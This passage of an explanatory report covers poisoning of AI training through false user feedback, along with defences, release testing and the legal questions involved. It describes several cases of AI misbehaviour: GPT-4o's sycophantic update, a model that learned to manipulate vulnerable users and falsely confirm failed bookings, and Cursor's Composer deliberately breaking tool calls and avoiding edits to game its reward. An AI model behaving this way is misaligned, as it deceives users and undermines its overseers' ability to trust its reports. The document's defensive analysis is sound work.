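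Many honest prompts also supply the content of the answer, such as when people paste in text to translate or edit, or ask the model to choose between two options. A developer can keep votes on these answers for training on translation and editing while excluding them from training on facts. Honest corrections are harder to keep. If a user tells the model that a law has changed and then upvotes the answer that repeats this, the filter discards the vote even though the user was right. The developer could have a person check the law in such cases.

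### Telling helpers from trolls

A developer can also look for users whose labels often seem wrong. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* with SafetyMix, a benchmark in which simulated users label messages as safe or unsafe. They drew the messages from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers and assigned about ten to each user. A training set had only 200 messages, half labelled by "helpers", who were always correct, and half by "trolls". Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

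To find suspicious labels, they divided the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part and compared its predictions with users' labels in the part left out. Some methods judged each label separately, while others also considered how often the classifier disagreed with the same user's other labels. The most successful method removed users with too many disagreements, then removed doubtful labels from the remaining users. A softer method scored each label by its own plausibility and that of the user's other labels.

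Error rates of the final classifier on clean test data:

| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Trolls using hard messages | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% |
| Remove doubtful labels | 5% | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Remove doubtful users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove doubtful users, then doubtful labels | 5% | 12% | 11% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 30% |
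| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% | 5% |

Judging each user's feedback as a whole cut the error rate against ordinary trolls from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect knowledge would allow. When there were no trolls, most of the methods raised the error rate slightly because they threw away good data. Against ordinary trolls, the most successful method caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were not troll examples.

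All the methods in the table made matters worse against gaslight trolls, who submit only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because no messages of this kind were correctly labelled. A targeted attack on a rare subject poses much the same problem, since few honest users have voted on that subject and the checking model has little to compare the false votes with. Attackers can also vote only once per account, which leaves no other votes to judge each account by.

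In a test on 527 messages sent to BlenderBot 3, the combined score again found bad examples better than judging each message separately did. The test measured the quality of the messages and did not check whether people voted honestly.

### Averages that ignore extremes

When accounts can push the model by different amounts, a few extreme values can dominate an ordinary average. Suppose seven honest accounts raise a score by 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 points, while two attackers each lower it by 50. The average for the honest accounts is 2, but the average for all nine is about −9.6. The median, which is the middle value, is still 2. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest, is 1.6 if the top two and bottom two are removed.

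The attackers gain nothing by exaggerating. If they had each submitted 1 instead of −50, the trimmed mean would still have been 1.6. They need more accounts to have more effect. The median protects the honest result only while honest users outnumber attackers.

Medians and trimmed means do little for plain up or down votes, which have no extremes. The median of 40 votes is the majority verdict, so 17 false downvotes still reverse it. Trimming can also erase an honest minority. On the rare subject, where 30% of raters dislike the answer, trimming a tenth of the votes from each end reduces that share to 25%, and trimming 30% from each end removes it completely. Both methods are more useful after the developer has combined each account's feedback into a single number, so that an account can't gain influence by voting more often or more extremely.

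### Training that tolerates false labels

Developers can also change the training formula so that it allows for mistakes. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, assumes that each comparison has the same known chance ε of naming the wrong answer as the better one. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

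Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the label as given, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. If mistakes are random, the reversed terms cancel on average and leave the loss that correct labels would have produced. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

Coordinated attackers don't make random mistakes. *PLC-DPO* (2026) notes that losses of this type target random flips, and a short calculation shows what can go wrong when the flips are deliberate. If a share *p* of comparisons favour one answer, Robust DPO treats the true share as

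$$\frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With ε at 0.1, the formula increases a majority of 55% to 56.25%. This corrects for random errors, which make a majority look smaller than it is. If false votes created the majority, the correction helps the attacker. With β at 0.1, the correction raises the largest possible change in the odds from 7.4-fold to about 12-fold.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes two defences against deliberately flipped preference labels. Trim-K removes the *K* comparisons with the greatest impact on training, and Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight. For a simplified class of models, the paper proves limits on how far any attack with at most *K* flips can move the result. An attacker can exceed *K* or spread the attack over comparisons with less impact. The defences also affect honest users,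 because some of the most informative comparisons are removed or given less weight even when nobody is attacking.

### Raters who vote strategically

People who exaggerate what they really want can distort a system even if they don't mean to sabotage it. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by giving false feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof.

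One example has two raters, whom we can call Ann and Ben. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each of them. Answer B is worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben. A system that adds up their values picks A, which scores 1 against 0.75. But if Ann pretends to dislike the quality that Ben wants, A appears to be worth nothing to her, so its score falls to 0.5 and the system picks B. Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

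Complete protection can also greatly reduce the benefit to the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters can do *k* times worse than the best possible result. With ten raters, the group might get only a tenth of the benefit it could have had. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options. The group does very badly if everyone else wants the opposite of what that person wants, or if nobody likes either option. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

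They then propose a compromise that works if the system can adjust each quality of its answers independently. It estimates every rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each quality and allows for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour with the best worst-case result. Raters can still gain by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as each of them provides more comparisons. Leaving out constants, the limit on the group's loss is

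$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where *d* is the number of qualities and *n* is the number of comparisons from each rater. With 100 raters and 10 qualities, bringing the second term down to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons from each person. Real data may need far fewer, since this is only an upper limit, but the method clearly suits a small panel better than a million users who each vote twice. It also protects against individuals, not groups. Someone who controls 51 of 100 accounts controls every median.

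### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes tries to reduce the power of groups by rewarding support from people with different views. Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

The average rating is μ, and $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is. The number $f_u$ is the rater's position on a single scale of viewpoints, which X infers from past ratings, and $f_n$ measures which way the note leans. The term $i_n$ measures the note's helpfulness that viewpoints don't explain. If everyone on one side likes a note and everyone on the other side dislikes it, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for the pattern, so extra supporters from the same side do little to raise $i_n$. A note appears publicly only if its $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and it passes several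 other tests.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the calculation also treats a note as if it started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with 10 real ratings therefore needs an average of at least 0.76 for the helpfulness that viewpoints don't explain, while a note with 100 needs 0.44. This makes it harder for a small burst of false support to promote a new note, but also delays good notes that few people have rated.

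Attackers can fake broad agreement by giving their accounts rating histories that make them look like people with different views. Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack on the central formula of X's Community Notes, using real ratings up to January 2025. For 7% of notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten ratings could push the note over the threshold. The share rose to 10.7% if the accounts could take up any viewpoint found among real raters. In rare cases, rating a note "not helpful" raised its score. The simulation left out X's other safeguards, so an attack on the live system should be harder. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, which gave them inside knowledge but also a stake in how safe the system looks.

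Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one, because publication needs support from both sides and an attacker only has to reduce support on one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters coordinated against helpful notes with a particular leaning, none of those notes appeared, while other notes were unaffected. When raters were more polarised, 5% could be enough to block most of the targeted notes. X has a filter that excludes people whose ratings too often differ from the final verdict, but it failed when about 12% of raters consistently voted down every helpful note, because their votes were changing the verdicts used to judge them.

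A small group could reach a share of 5% to 20% on most notes, because only a few people rate them. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets from Conservative politicians, and an unusually high proportion of those notes disappeared. Outsiders can't be sure how many would have disappeared without those votes. The accounts weren't always wrong about the facts, and nobody knows who ran them.

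The agreement requirement greatly hinders honest users. Laprevotte reports that only about 9% of notes are ever published, on average 26 hours after the post. In June 2026, a post claiming that a Los Angeles mayoral candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes got 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026) describes in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* how dozens of people wrote notes correcting it, but none reached consensus. In October, NewsGuard found that the system had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

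Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. The rule caps the weight of each rating and requires that the note would still qualify if it received one more hostile rating of maximum weight. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule selected 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. A sample of raters judged those others about as good as the notes that only X published. A margin of one rating offers little protection against a group of five, and a wider margin would delay more notes.

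A chatbot developer would find this kind of ranking hard to copy. Community Notes can infer viewpoints because many people rate the same notes, whereas most chatbot answers have only one reader. The developer would have to group answers that make the same claim and collect votes on each group. Even then, the ranking would help mainly on subjects that divide users along familiar lines. Attackers can easily fake agreement across viewpoints about an invented animal or a piece of insecure code, because neither is a political subject.

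### Minorities and mass complaints

Many of these defences could suppress the feedback an operator most needs. Suppose the model keeps mistranslating a medical term in a language spoken by 1% of users. Those users may complain within days of each other, from new accounts, and contradict a majority who have never noticed the fault. This pattern would also suggest a coordinated attack. After a bad update, thousands of honest users might complain at once and look even more suspicious.

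Removing the defences wouldn't protect these users, though, because small groups are the easiest to outvote. The risk to minorities also depends on the defence. Counting one vote per account treats all opinions the same, but filters that penalise feedback for disagreeing with the majority, or with the model's own predictions, are much more likely to remove unusual but honest opinions. An operator can use such filters to flag feedback for a person to review instead of deleting it automatically.

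A complaint can be useful without immediately affecting training. One accurate report of a mistranslation is enough for a translator to confirm the fault, however many people voted the other way. During a mass complaint, the operator can pause training on the affected subject while staff investigate. Investigating takes time and money, and it works less well for matters of taste, where nobody can look up the right answer. For those, the operator can ask a random sample of the people affected. A sample of 1,000 from all users would include only about ten speakers of the language, so the operator would have to sample the speakers separately.

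Operators can also measure how much honest feedback each filter discards by running it on votes from people they have good reason to trust. They can then compare the results across languages, subjects and account ages. If a filter rejects 2% of these votes in English and 20% in Hungarian, Hungarian speakers lose ten times the share of their votes to a filter that protects everyone, and the operator should change the filter or have someone review Hungarian votes by hand.

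## Checking an update before release and undoing a bad one

Some malicious feedback will get past any filter on accounts and votes, so an operator also has to check what each update did to the model. A release gate is the set of tests an updated model must pass before it reaches users. In April 2025, OpenAI's release gate let through a version of GPT‑4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

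### GPT‑4o's flattering update

The update combined several changes, including better use of votes, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways. Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions, on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experts inside the company chatted with it, informally called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block the release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new model in an A/B test, which compared votes, preferences and patterns of use.

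The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against a few experts' unease, and it decided to release the update.

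The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and users' reactions had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

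User votes helped both to train the new model and to judge it in the A/B test. As in Cursor's test, anything that distorts the training signal can therefore distort the test result too. At least part of the check before release should rest on evidence that users can't supply, such as checked facts or the judgement of paid reviewers.

The case shows that an update can pass four kinds of check and still have a fault that users notice within days, if none of the checks measures that fault. It doesn't show how much false votes alone could achieve, because no attacker was involved and OpenAI changed several things at once. A targeted attack would be harder to catch, since the flattery affected conversations on every subject, while a false claim about a small company might reach only a few people a week.

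OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. The volunteer tests have benefits but also a drawback, because attackers can volunteer too. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should also make attacks with false feedback harder to carry out, because an attacker would have to keep accounts active for longer.

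### Why average scores miss narrow changes

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how a model can become dangerous to a few people while its test scores stay the same. They trained Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users. In each round they collected conversations, selected those with the best and worst ratings, and used them to update the model with KTO.

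In one setting, users confided in the chatbot as they might in a therapist. Some of them, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character and behaved well with everyone else. In one pair of conversations, a chef sent the same message about losing control and shouting at colleagues and family. The model praised the chef's courage in admitting the harm when the notes described an independent person, but blamed the colleagues and family for being weak when the notes described a gullible one.

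Williams and colleagues then ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, where a lower score is better:

| Training on therapy conversations | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments on users' work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

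The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on these tests than the original model. Mixing in safety examples improved the scores further but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, so an operator who relied on the scores would have thought the problem was solved.

Averaging partly explains this. If harmful answers rise from none to 80% among 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points. But the public tests didn't contain the notes that triggered the behaviour, so there was no reason to expect even that small rise in their results. General tests miss poisoned facts in the same way. The model's score on a test of general ability fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% after the most direct attack by Hillel and colleagues, because nothing in the test concerned the falsehoods they had planted.

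In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed but users couldn't see the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations but learned to talk people out of booking instead. A release gate that tested only for false confirmations would have passed the retrained chatbot.

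The users and their ratings were simulated, and the ratings may have been more consistent than real people's. None of the simulated users was an attacker, though Williams and colleagues list deliberate poisoning among the reasons real feedback might reward harm. They advise inspecting outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training and writing tests for the specific harm. Only the developer can do this properly, because outsiders don't have those conversations.

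### Testing the subjects an attacker would choose

An operator can start by testing subjects where honest votes are few or evenly split, then add those where a false answer could do serious harm, such as medicine doses, investments and security settings in code. A subject that suddenly receives ten times its usual feedback in the latest batch is also worth testing, even if it fits neither group, because attackers have to vote on something close to their target.

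For each subject, the operator asks the question as an ordinary user would and compares the new model's answers with those of a frozen earlier model, because models make mistakes even when nobody has attacked them. Twenty answers from each model would usually reveal a jump from 5% false answers to 51%, which Hillel and colleagues produced in one of their multiple-choice tests. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes more than 400 answers from each. For 500 subjects, the 20-answer test needs 10,000 answers from the new model and the larger one needs over 200,000, so an operator might run the smaller test on every version and the larger one weekly.

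At the usual 5% significance threshold, testing 500 subjects would raise about 25 false alarms per update even if nothing had changed. The system can automatically retest the flagged subjects with more answers and alert a person only if the difference remains.

The frozen model should date from well before the update, because small changes add up, as they do under an influence cap. If a gate compared each version only with the one before and let false answers rise by two percentage points each time, five updates a day could add 70 points in a week. Comparing each version with the same older model catches this drift. The operator still has to replace the frozen model from time to time as honest improvements build up. Before each replacement, people should review the sensitive subjects so that the effects of a successful attack don't become part of the new baseline.

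A staged rollout, which gives the new version to a small share of users first, limits how many people a bad update can harm, but it is poor at finding rare faults. For example, if 200 people a day ask about a company and 1% of users have the new model, only about two people a day will see the new model's answer.

### The faults Cursor found in production

Cursor has described two of the tricks that Composer learned for raising its reward. No attacker was involved, but false feedback and a badly designed reward both make a model learn something its developer didn't intend, and the same monitoring can reveal either problem.

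The first fault came from a rule about invalid data. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a set format, and Cursor threw away training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. With a simplified reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt with a chance *p* of success is worth

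$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

on average, while a broken call is worth 0. Breaking the call therefore pays whenever success is less likely than failure. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the team noticed.

In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, so no single conversation would have looked wrong. But Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing an edit had fallen steeply, and it changed the reward so that the rate became stable.

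Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks hard to sustain, and that each attempt is in effect a bug report. This is convincing for faults that annoy most users or change a total that somebody monitors, but less so for insecure code, which runs normally and may please the person who receives it. To catch insecure code, an operator could run an automatic security scanner on samples of the model's code and track how often each type of flaw appears.

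The broken tool calls also show that filtering has risks, because discarding data changes what a model learns. If an operator deletes every group of near-identical complaints as suspicious, attackers could submit many copies of an honest complaint to try to get the original deleted too.

### Fast updates and slow discovery

OpenAI took about two days after the rollout to conclude that the GPT‑4o update was bad. A system that updates every five hours, as Composer did, would have released nine or ten more versions in that time, each trained partly on conversations with a faulty model. Going back to the last good version would also have discarded what the system had learned from honest users over those two days.

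Slower updates don't guarantee that a developer will find the cause of a problem in time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models gradually developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI first investigated in November, after releasing GPT‑5.1, but the numbers didn't seem alarming. By the time it found the cause months later, GPT‑5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit.

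The longer feedback waits before it enters training, the more likely staff are to notice in time that something is wrong with it. An operator can let feedback on ordinary subjects enter the next update but hold feedback on sensitive or little-discussed subjects for a week, so that reviewers can look for sudden bursts and for accounts that vote together. The drawback is that the held feedback concerns an older version of the model, and Jackson and colleagues say that such data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

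Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A bad update to one of these would harm only that organisation, but there would be fewer honest users whose feedback could outweigh an attacker's.

Saved checkpoints let an operator undo an update and find out when a change in behaviour began. If a model has had 150 updates in a month, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint for the false answer, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eight tests are enough to find the first affected version, provided the false answer persisted once it appeared. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, so an operator may prefer to keep every version for a week and one a day after that. The operator also has to keep the feedback used for each update to be able to find out why the behaviour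 changed.

### Tracing a change to its cause

OpenAI's search for the cause of ChatGPT's goblin mentions is a useful example of tracing because the company explained its steps. It first looked at where the habit was most common. The "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT offered at the time, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI next compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

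OpenAI had applied the reward only in conversations with the Nerdy personality, but the habit had also spread to conversations without it. Some of the model's answers later became training examples, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. An operator who deletes false votes should likewise search other training sets for answers that the poisoned model wrote.

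Searching by subject won't find every cause. Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. In the simplest version, let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on the suspect answer, meaning the direction in which changing the weights would make that answer less likely. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for feedback example *i*. A small training step of size η on that example changes the loss on the suspect answer by approximately

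$$-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_s.$$

If the product $g_i\cdot g_s$ is positive, training on the example made the suspect answer more likely. A single vote's effect may be too small to notice, but an investigator can add up the estimates for all votes from one account or a group of linked accounts.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect complex biases among the people who label data for a reward model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests tracing methods for language models by hiding a few harmful examples among many harmless ones and checking whether a method ranks the hidden examples highest. Researchers have to plant the examples because nobody knows the true causes in ordinary training data. A high influence score is therefore a reason to examine a vote, but it is far from proof that the vote caused the harm.

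A stronger test is to retrain from the last good checkpoint twice, once with the suspect feedback and once without it. If the false answer returns only in the model trained with that feedback, and does so in repeated runs, the feedback caused it. This test also helps to rule out the operator's own mistakes, which caused the flattery and the goblins.

Removing only some of the poisoned data may not help. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that investigators usually identify only part of it, and that retraining on the rest can bring the hidden behaviour back. If an attacker cast 200 false votes and the operator finds half, 100 remain, as many as Hillel and colleagues needed for a measurable effect with fake financial news. It is safer to leave out all feedback on the subject from the period of the attack, then restore the honest votes after someone has checked them.

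Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting a finished model to remove the effect of chosen data. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only part of the poisoned data, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. But *MUBox* (2025), which compared unlearning methods on image classifiers, found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. An operator with a clean checkpoint and the original feedback will usually get a better result by retraining.

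### Responding to a suspected attack

The order of the first three steps depends on how serious the danger is. If the model is recommending a lethal dose, the operator should restore an older version immediately and copy the evidence at the same time.

1. Preserve the evidence. Stop automatic deletion, and copy the current weights, earlier checkpoints, feedback, account and connection records, reward settings and system prompts. Save the links between votes and accounts before any routine process removes them. Record a cryptographic hash of each file, which will reveal later changes, and note who handles it. Restrict access, since the conversations may contain private information.
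2. Pause training on the affected subject, or all training if nobody yet knows how far the problem extends.
3. Protect users. A change to the system prompt can help within hours, as it did for OpenAI. Then restore the latest checkpoint that passes a test on the affected subject. The version just before the first complaint may already be faulty.
4. Find the first affected checkpoint and list everything that changed in that update, including code, rewards and data from other sources.
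5. Examine the feedback on the subject, look for linked accounts, and retrain with and without the suspect votes. Keep the results of tests that point away from an attack as well as those that support it.
6. Train a clean replacement, removing any answers or reward models that the false feedback influenced. Run the sensitive-subject tests again before release.
7. Tell the people who may have relied on false answers, and add the attack to the release gate so that a repeat would fail.

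Staff should log their hours and expenses from the first day, because the cost of investigation and repair can matter in a CFAA case. They should also avoid publicly accusing whoever appears to have benefited from the attack, who may have had nothing to do with it.

### What European law requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act makes some of these duties law for high-risk AI systems. It requires such systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The goblins spread this way when the model's answers became its training data. Where appropriate, security measures must also prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. The article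 mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test, a waiting period or a number of saved checkpoints.

False votes fit the article's wording on data poisoning well, but they fall less clearly under its general duty to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, because a user with an account has permission to vote. An operator would be unwise to rely on that distinction, because the article names data poisoning separately.

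These duties apply to high-risk systems, not to every chatbot or coding assistant. According to the National Law Review, AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure is among the stand-alone systems classed as high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' choices could therefore fall under Article 15, but a general chatbot that learns from users' votes normally would not.

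*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for the stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI covered by EU product-safety laws, such as the laws on medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't settle whether a long series of small updates from user feedback could add up to a significant design change.

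Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. A recital to the EU AI Act, which explains the law's purpose, says this monitoring is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. It also describes a duty to report serious incidents, such as a malfunction that leads to death or serious damage to health. According to the law firm Steptoe, the 2026 amendment kept the duty to have a monitoring system and plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The EU's AI Office can order operators of systems it supervises to keep the data and documents the Office needs to check compliance, which is another reason to save the feedback behind each update.

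## When feedback is a damaging transmission under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Someone who casts false votes from an ordinary account doesn't break into anything, so most of the CFAA's rules against hacking don't fit. The main exception is the transmission provision, § 1030(a)(5)(A), which can apply even to people who are allowed to use the computer. It covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage, without authorization, to a protected computer (U.S. Code, *Title 18 § 1030*). Besides intent, which is a demanding requirement, a prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove a transmission, a protected computer, resulting damage, and a lack of authorization for that damage.

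The protected computer is the easiest of these elements to prove. The definition covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including one abroad if its use affects the United States. A commercial chatbot's servers plainly qualify. The model itself is not a computer, but its weights are data on those servers, and the CFAA defines damage as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data or software as well as of whole systems.

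Sections 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C) cover damage that a person causes recklessly or without any fault, but only if the person accessed the computer without authorization. They therefore add little against an attacker with a valid account.

None of the court decisions described below involved false training data. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar found little case law even on how courts would treat a claim based on a prompt in plain English. Applying the provision to feedback therefore means reasoning from cases about emails, radio signals and deleted files. Civil cases are useful even for judging the risk of prosecution because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) explains, courts interpret the CFAA the same way in civil and criminal cases.

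### Too many calls and emails

In September 2009 Pulte Homes, an American house builder, fired a construction worker. The Laborers' International Union of North America claimed that Pulte had fired him for wearing a union T-shirt. According to Pulte, the union then hired an auto-dialling service and urged its members to phone the company's sales offices and email three of its executives. Thousands of messages arrived. The calls clogged the voicemail system and kept customers from reaching the sales offices. Pulte's email system limited the number of messages in an inbox, so the emails stopped staff from reading or sending business mail.

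Pulte sued, and a district court dismissed the case. In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union of North America* (2011), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, revived the transmission claim but not the access claim. At that stage the judges had to assume Pulte's allegations were true, so they didn't decide whether the union had broken the law.

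The judges interpreted "damage" using dictionary definitions in which impairment means deterioration or weakening, integrity includes soundness and an "uncorrupted condition", and availability means that something can be used. They concluded that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the owner's ability to use data or a system. Pulte's missed calls and blocked emails met this test. The court also found the allegations of intent sufficient.

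The access claim failed because anyone was free to phone or email Pulte without a password. The court compared the company's systems to an unprotected website. Pulte's complaints about the number, frequency and content of the messages showed at most that the union had exceeded its authorized access, which § 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C) don't cover.

The Pulte decision helps operators who invite feedback, because the transmission claim survived even though Pulte had invited the public to get in touch. But the court emphasised that the harm came from the "volume of the communications, and not their content". Feedback poisoning usually works through content, and the 200 false examples in the standard experiment by Hillel and colleagues wouldn't slow a server.

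The Sixth Circuit compared Pulte's case with several others, including these four:

| Case | What the defendant sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Mitra* (7th Cir. 2005) | Radio data that disrupted an emergency communications system | Conviction upheld |
| *United States v. Carlson* (3d Cir. 2006) | Thousands of emails to one inbox | Conviction upheld |
| *America Online v. National Health Care Discount* (N.D. Iowa 2000) | Bulk unsolicited email | Slowdowns can be damage, but the judge didn't rule for AOL without a trial |
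| *Czech v. Wall Street on Demand* (D. Minn. 2009) | Unwanted text messages | Transmission claim dismissed |

All four cases depended on whether the system could still carry other people's messages. Czech lost because she didn't claim that the unwanted texts had stopped her from sending or receiving anything else. *Mitra* is the closest to feedback poisoning, because the defendant's data interfered with how a computer allocated radio channels, but the harm was still that public-safety officers couldn't communicate. The America Online decision is weaker support than it looks. Balasubramani, in *Email and Phone Advocacy Campaign Can Violate the Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, points out that the judge thought it unclear whether the emails had caused any damage, and doubted that federal law at the time covered spam from people who weren't AOL members.

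Balasubramani also found the Sixth Circuit's ruling troubling for free speech. Political and consumer groups regularly ask supporters to contact a company, and Pulte alleged little technical interference beyond the auto-dialler. A group that openly asked its members to downvote a chatbot's answers on a particular subject could make the same objection.

### Whether a vote is a transmission

Pressing a thumbs-down button sends data over the internet to the developer's server, which seems to be a transmission of information. In 2023, a federal court in Georgia gave a broad definition, quoted by Albert and colleagues: "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". A vote that enters an automatic training system fits this definition well.

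Other judges have been more cautious. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk about how to ride the subway for free, arguing that the talk would be a transmission of information. At a hearing, the judge observed that the provision lists "information" beside "program", "code" and "command", which suggests a more technical meaning. The case settled without a written opinion on the point. Unlike the students' talk, though, a vote goes straight to a computer that processes it. In an earlier case, the Seventh Circuit doubted whether Congress meant every keystroke to count as a transmission. That objection has less force against a vote, which travels from a user's device to someone else's server.

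Implicit feedback is less straightforward because the software reports that a programmer has kept an edit, and the programmer may not think of this as sending anything. The provision covers anyone who "causes" a transmission, so it probably doesn't matter whose software sends the report, but what the user knew about the process would still matter.

A user who submits false feedback sends it directly to the developer, which avoids one difficulty in establishing liability. That difficulty arises when an attacker publishes false web pages and waits for a developer to collect them. Albert and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and another person's AI system fetches it. They see the innocent person's role in the transmission as a reason to limit the attacker's liability.

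### Whether a changed model is a damaged one

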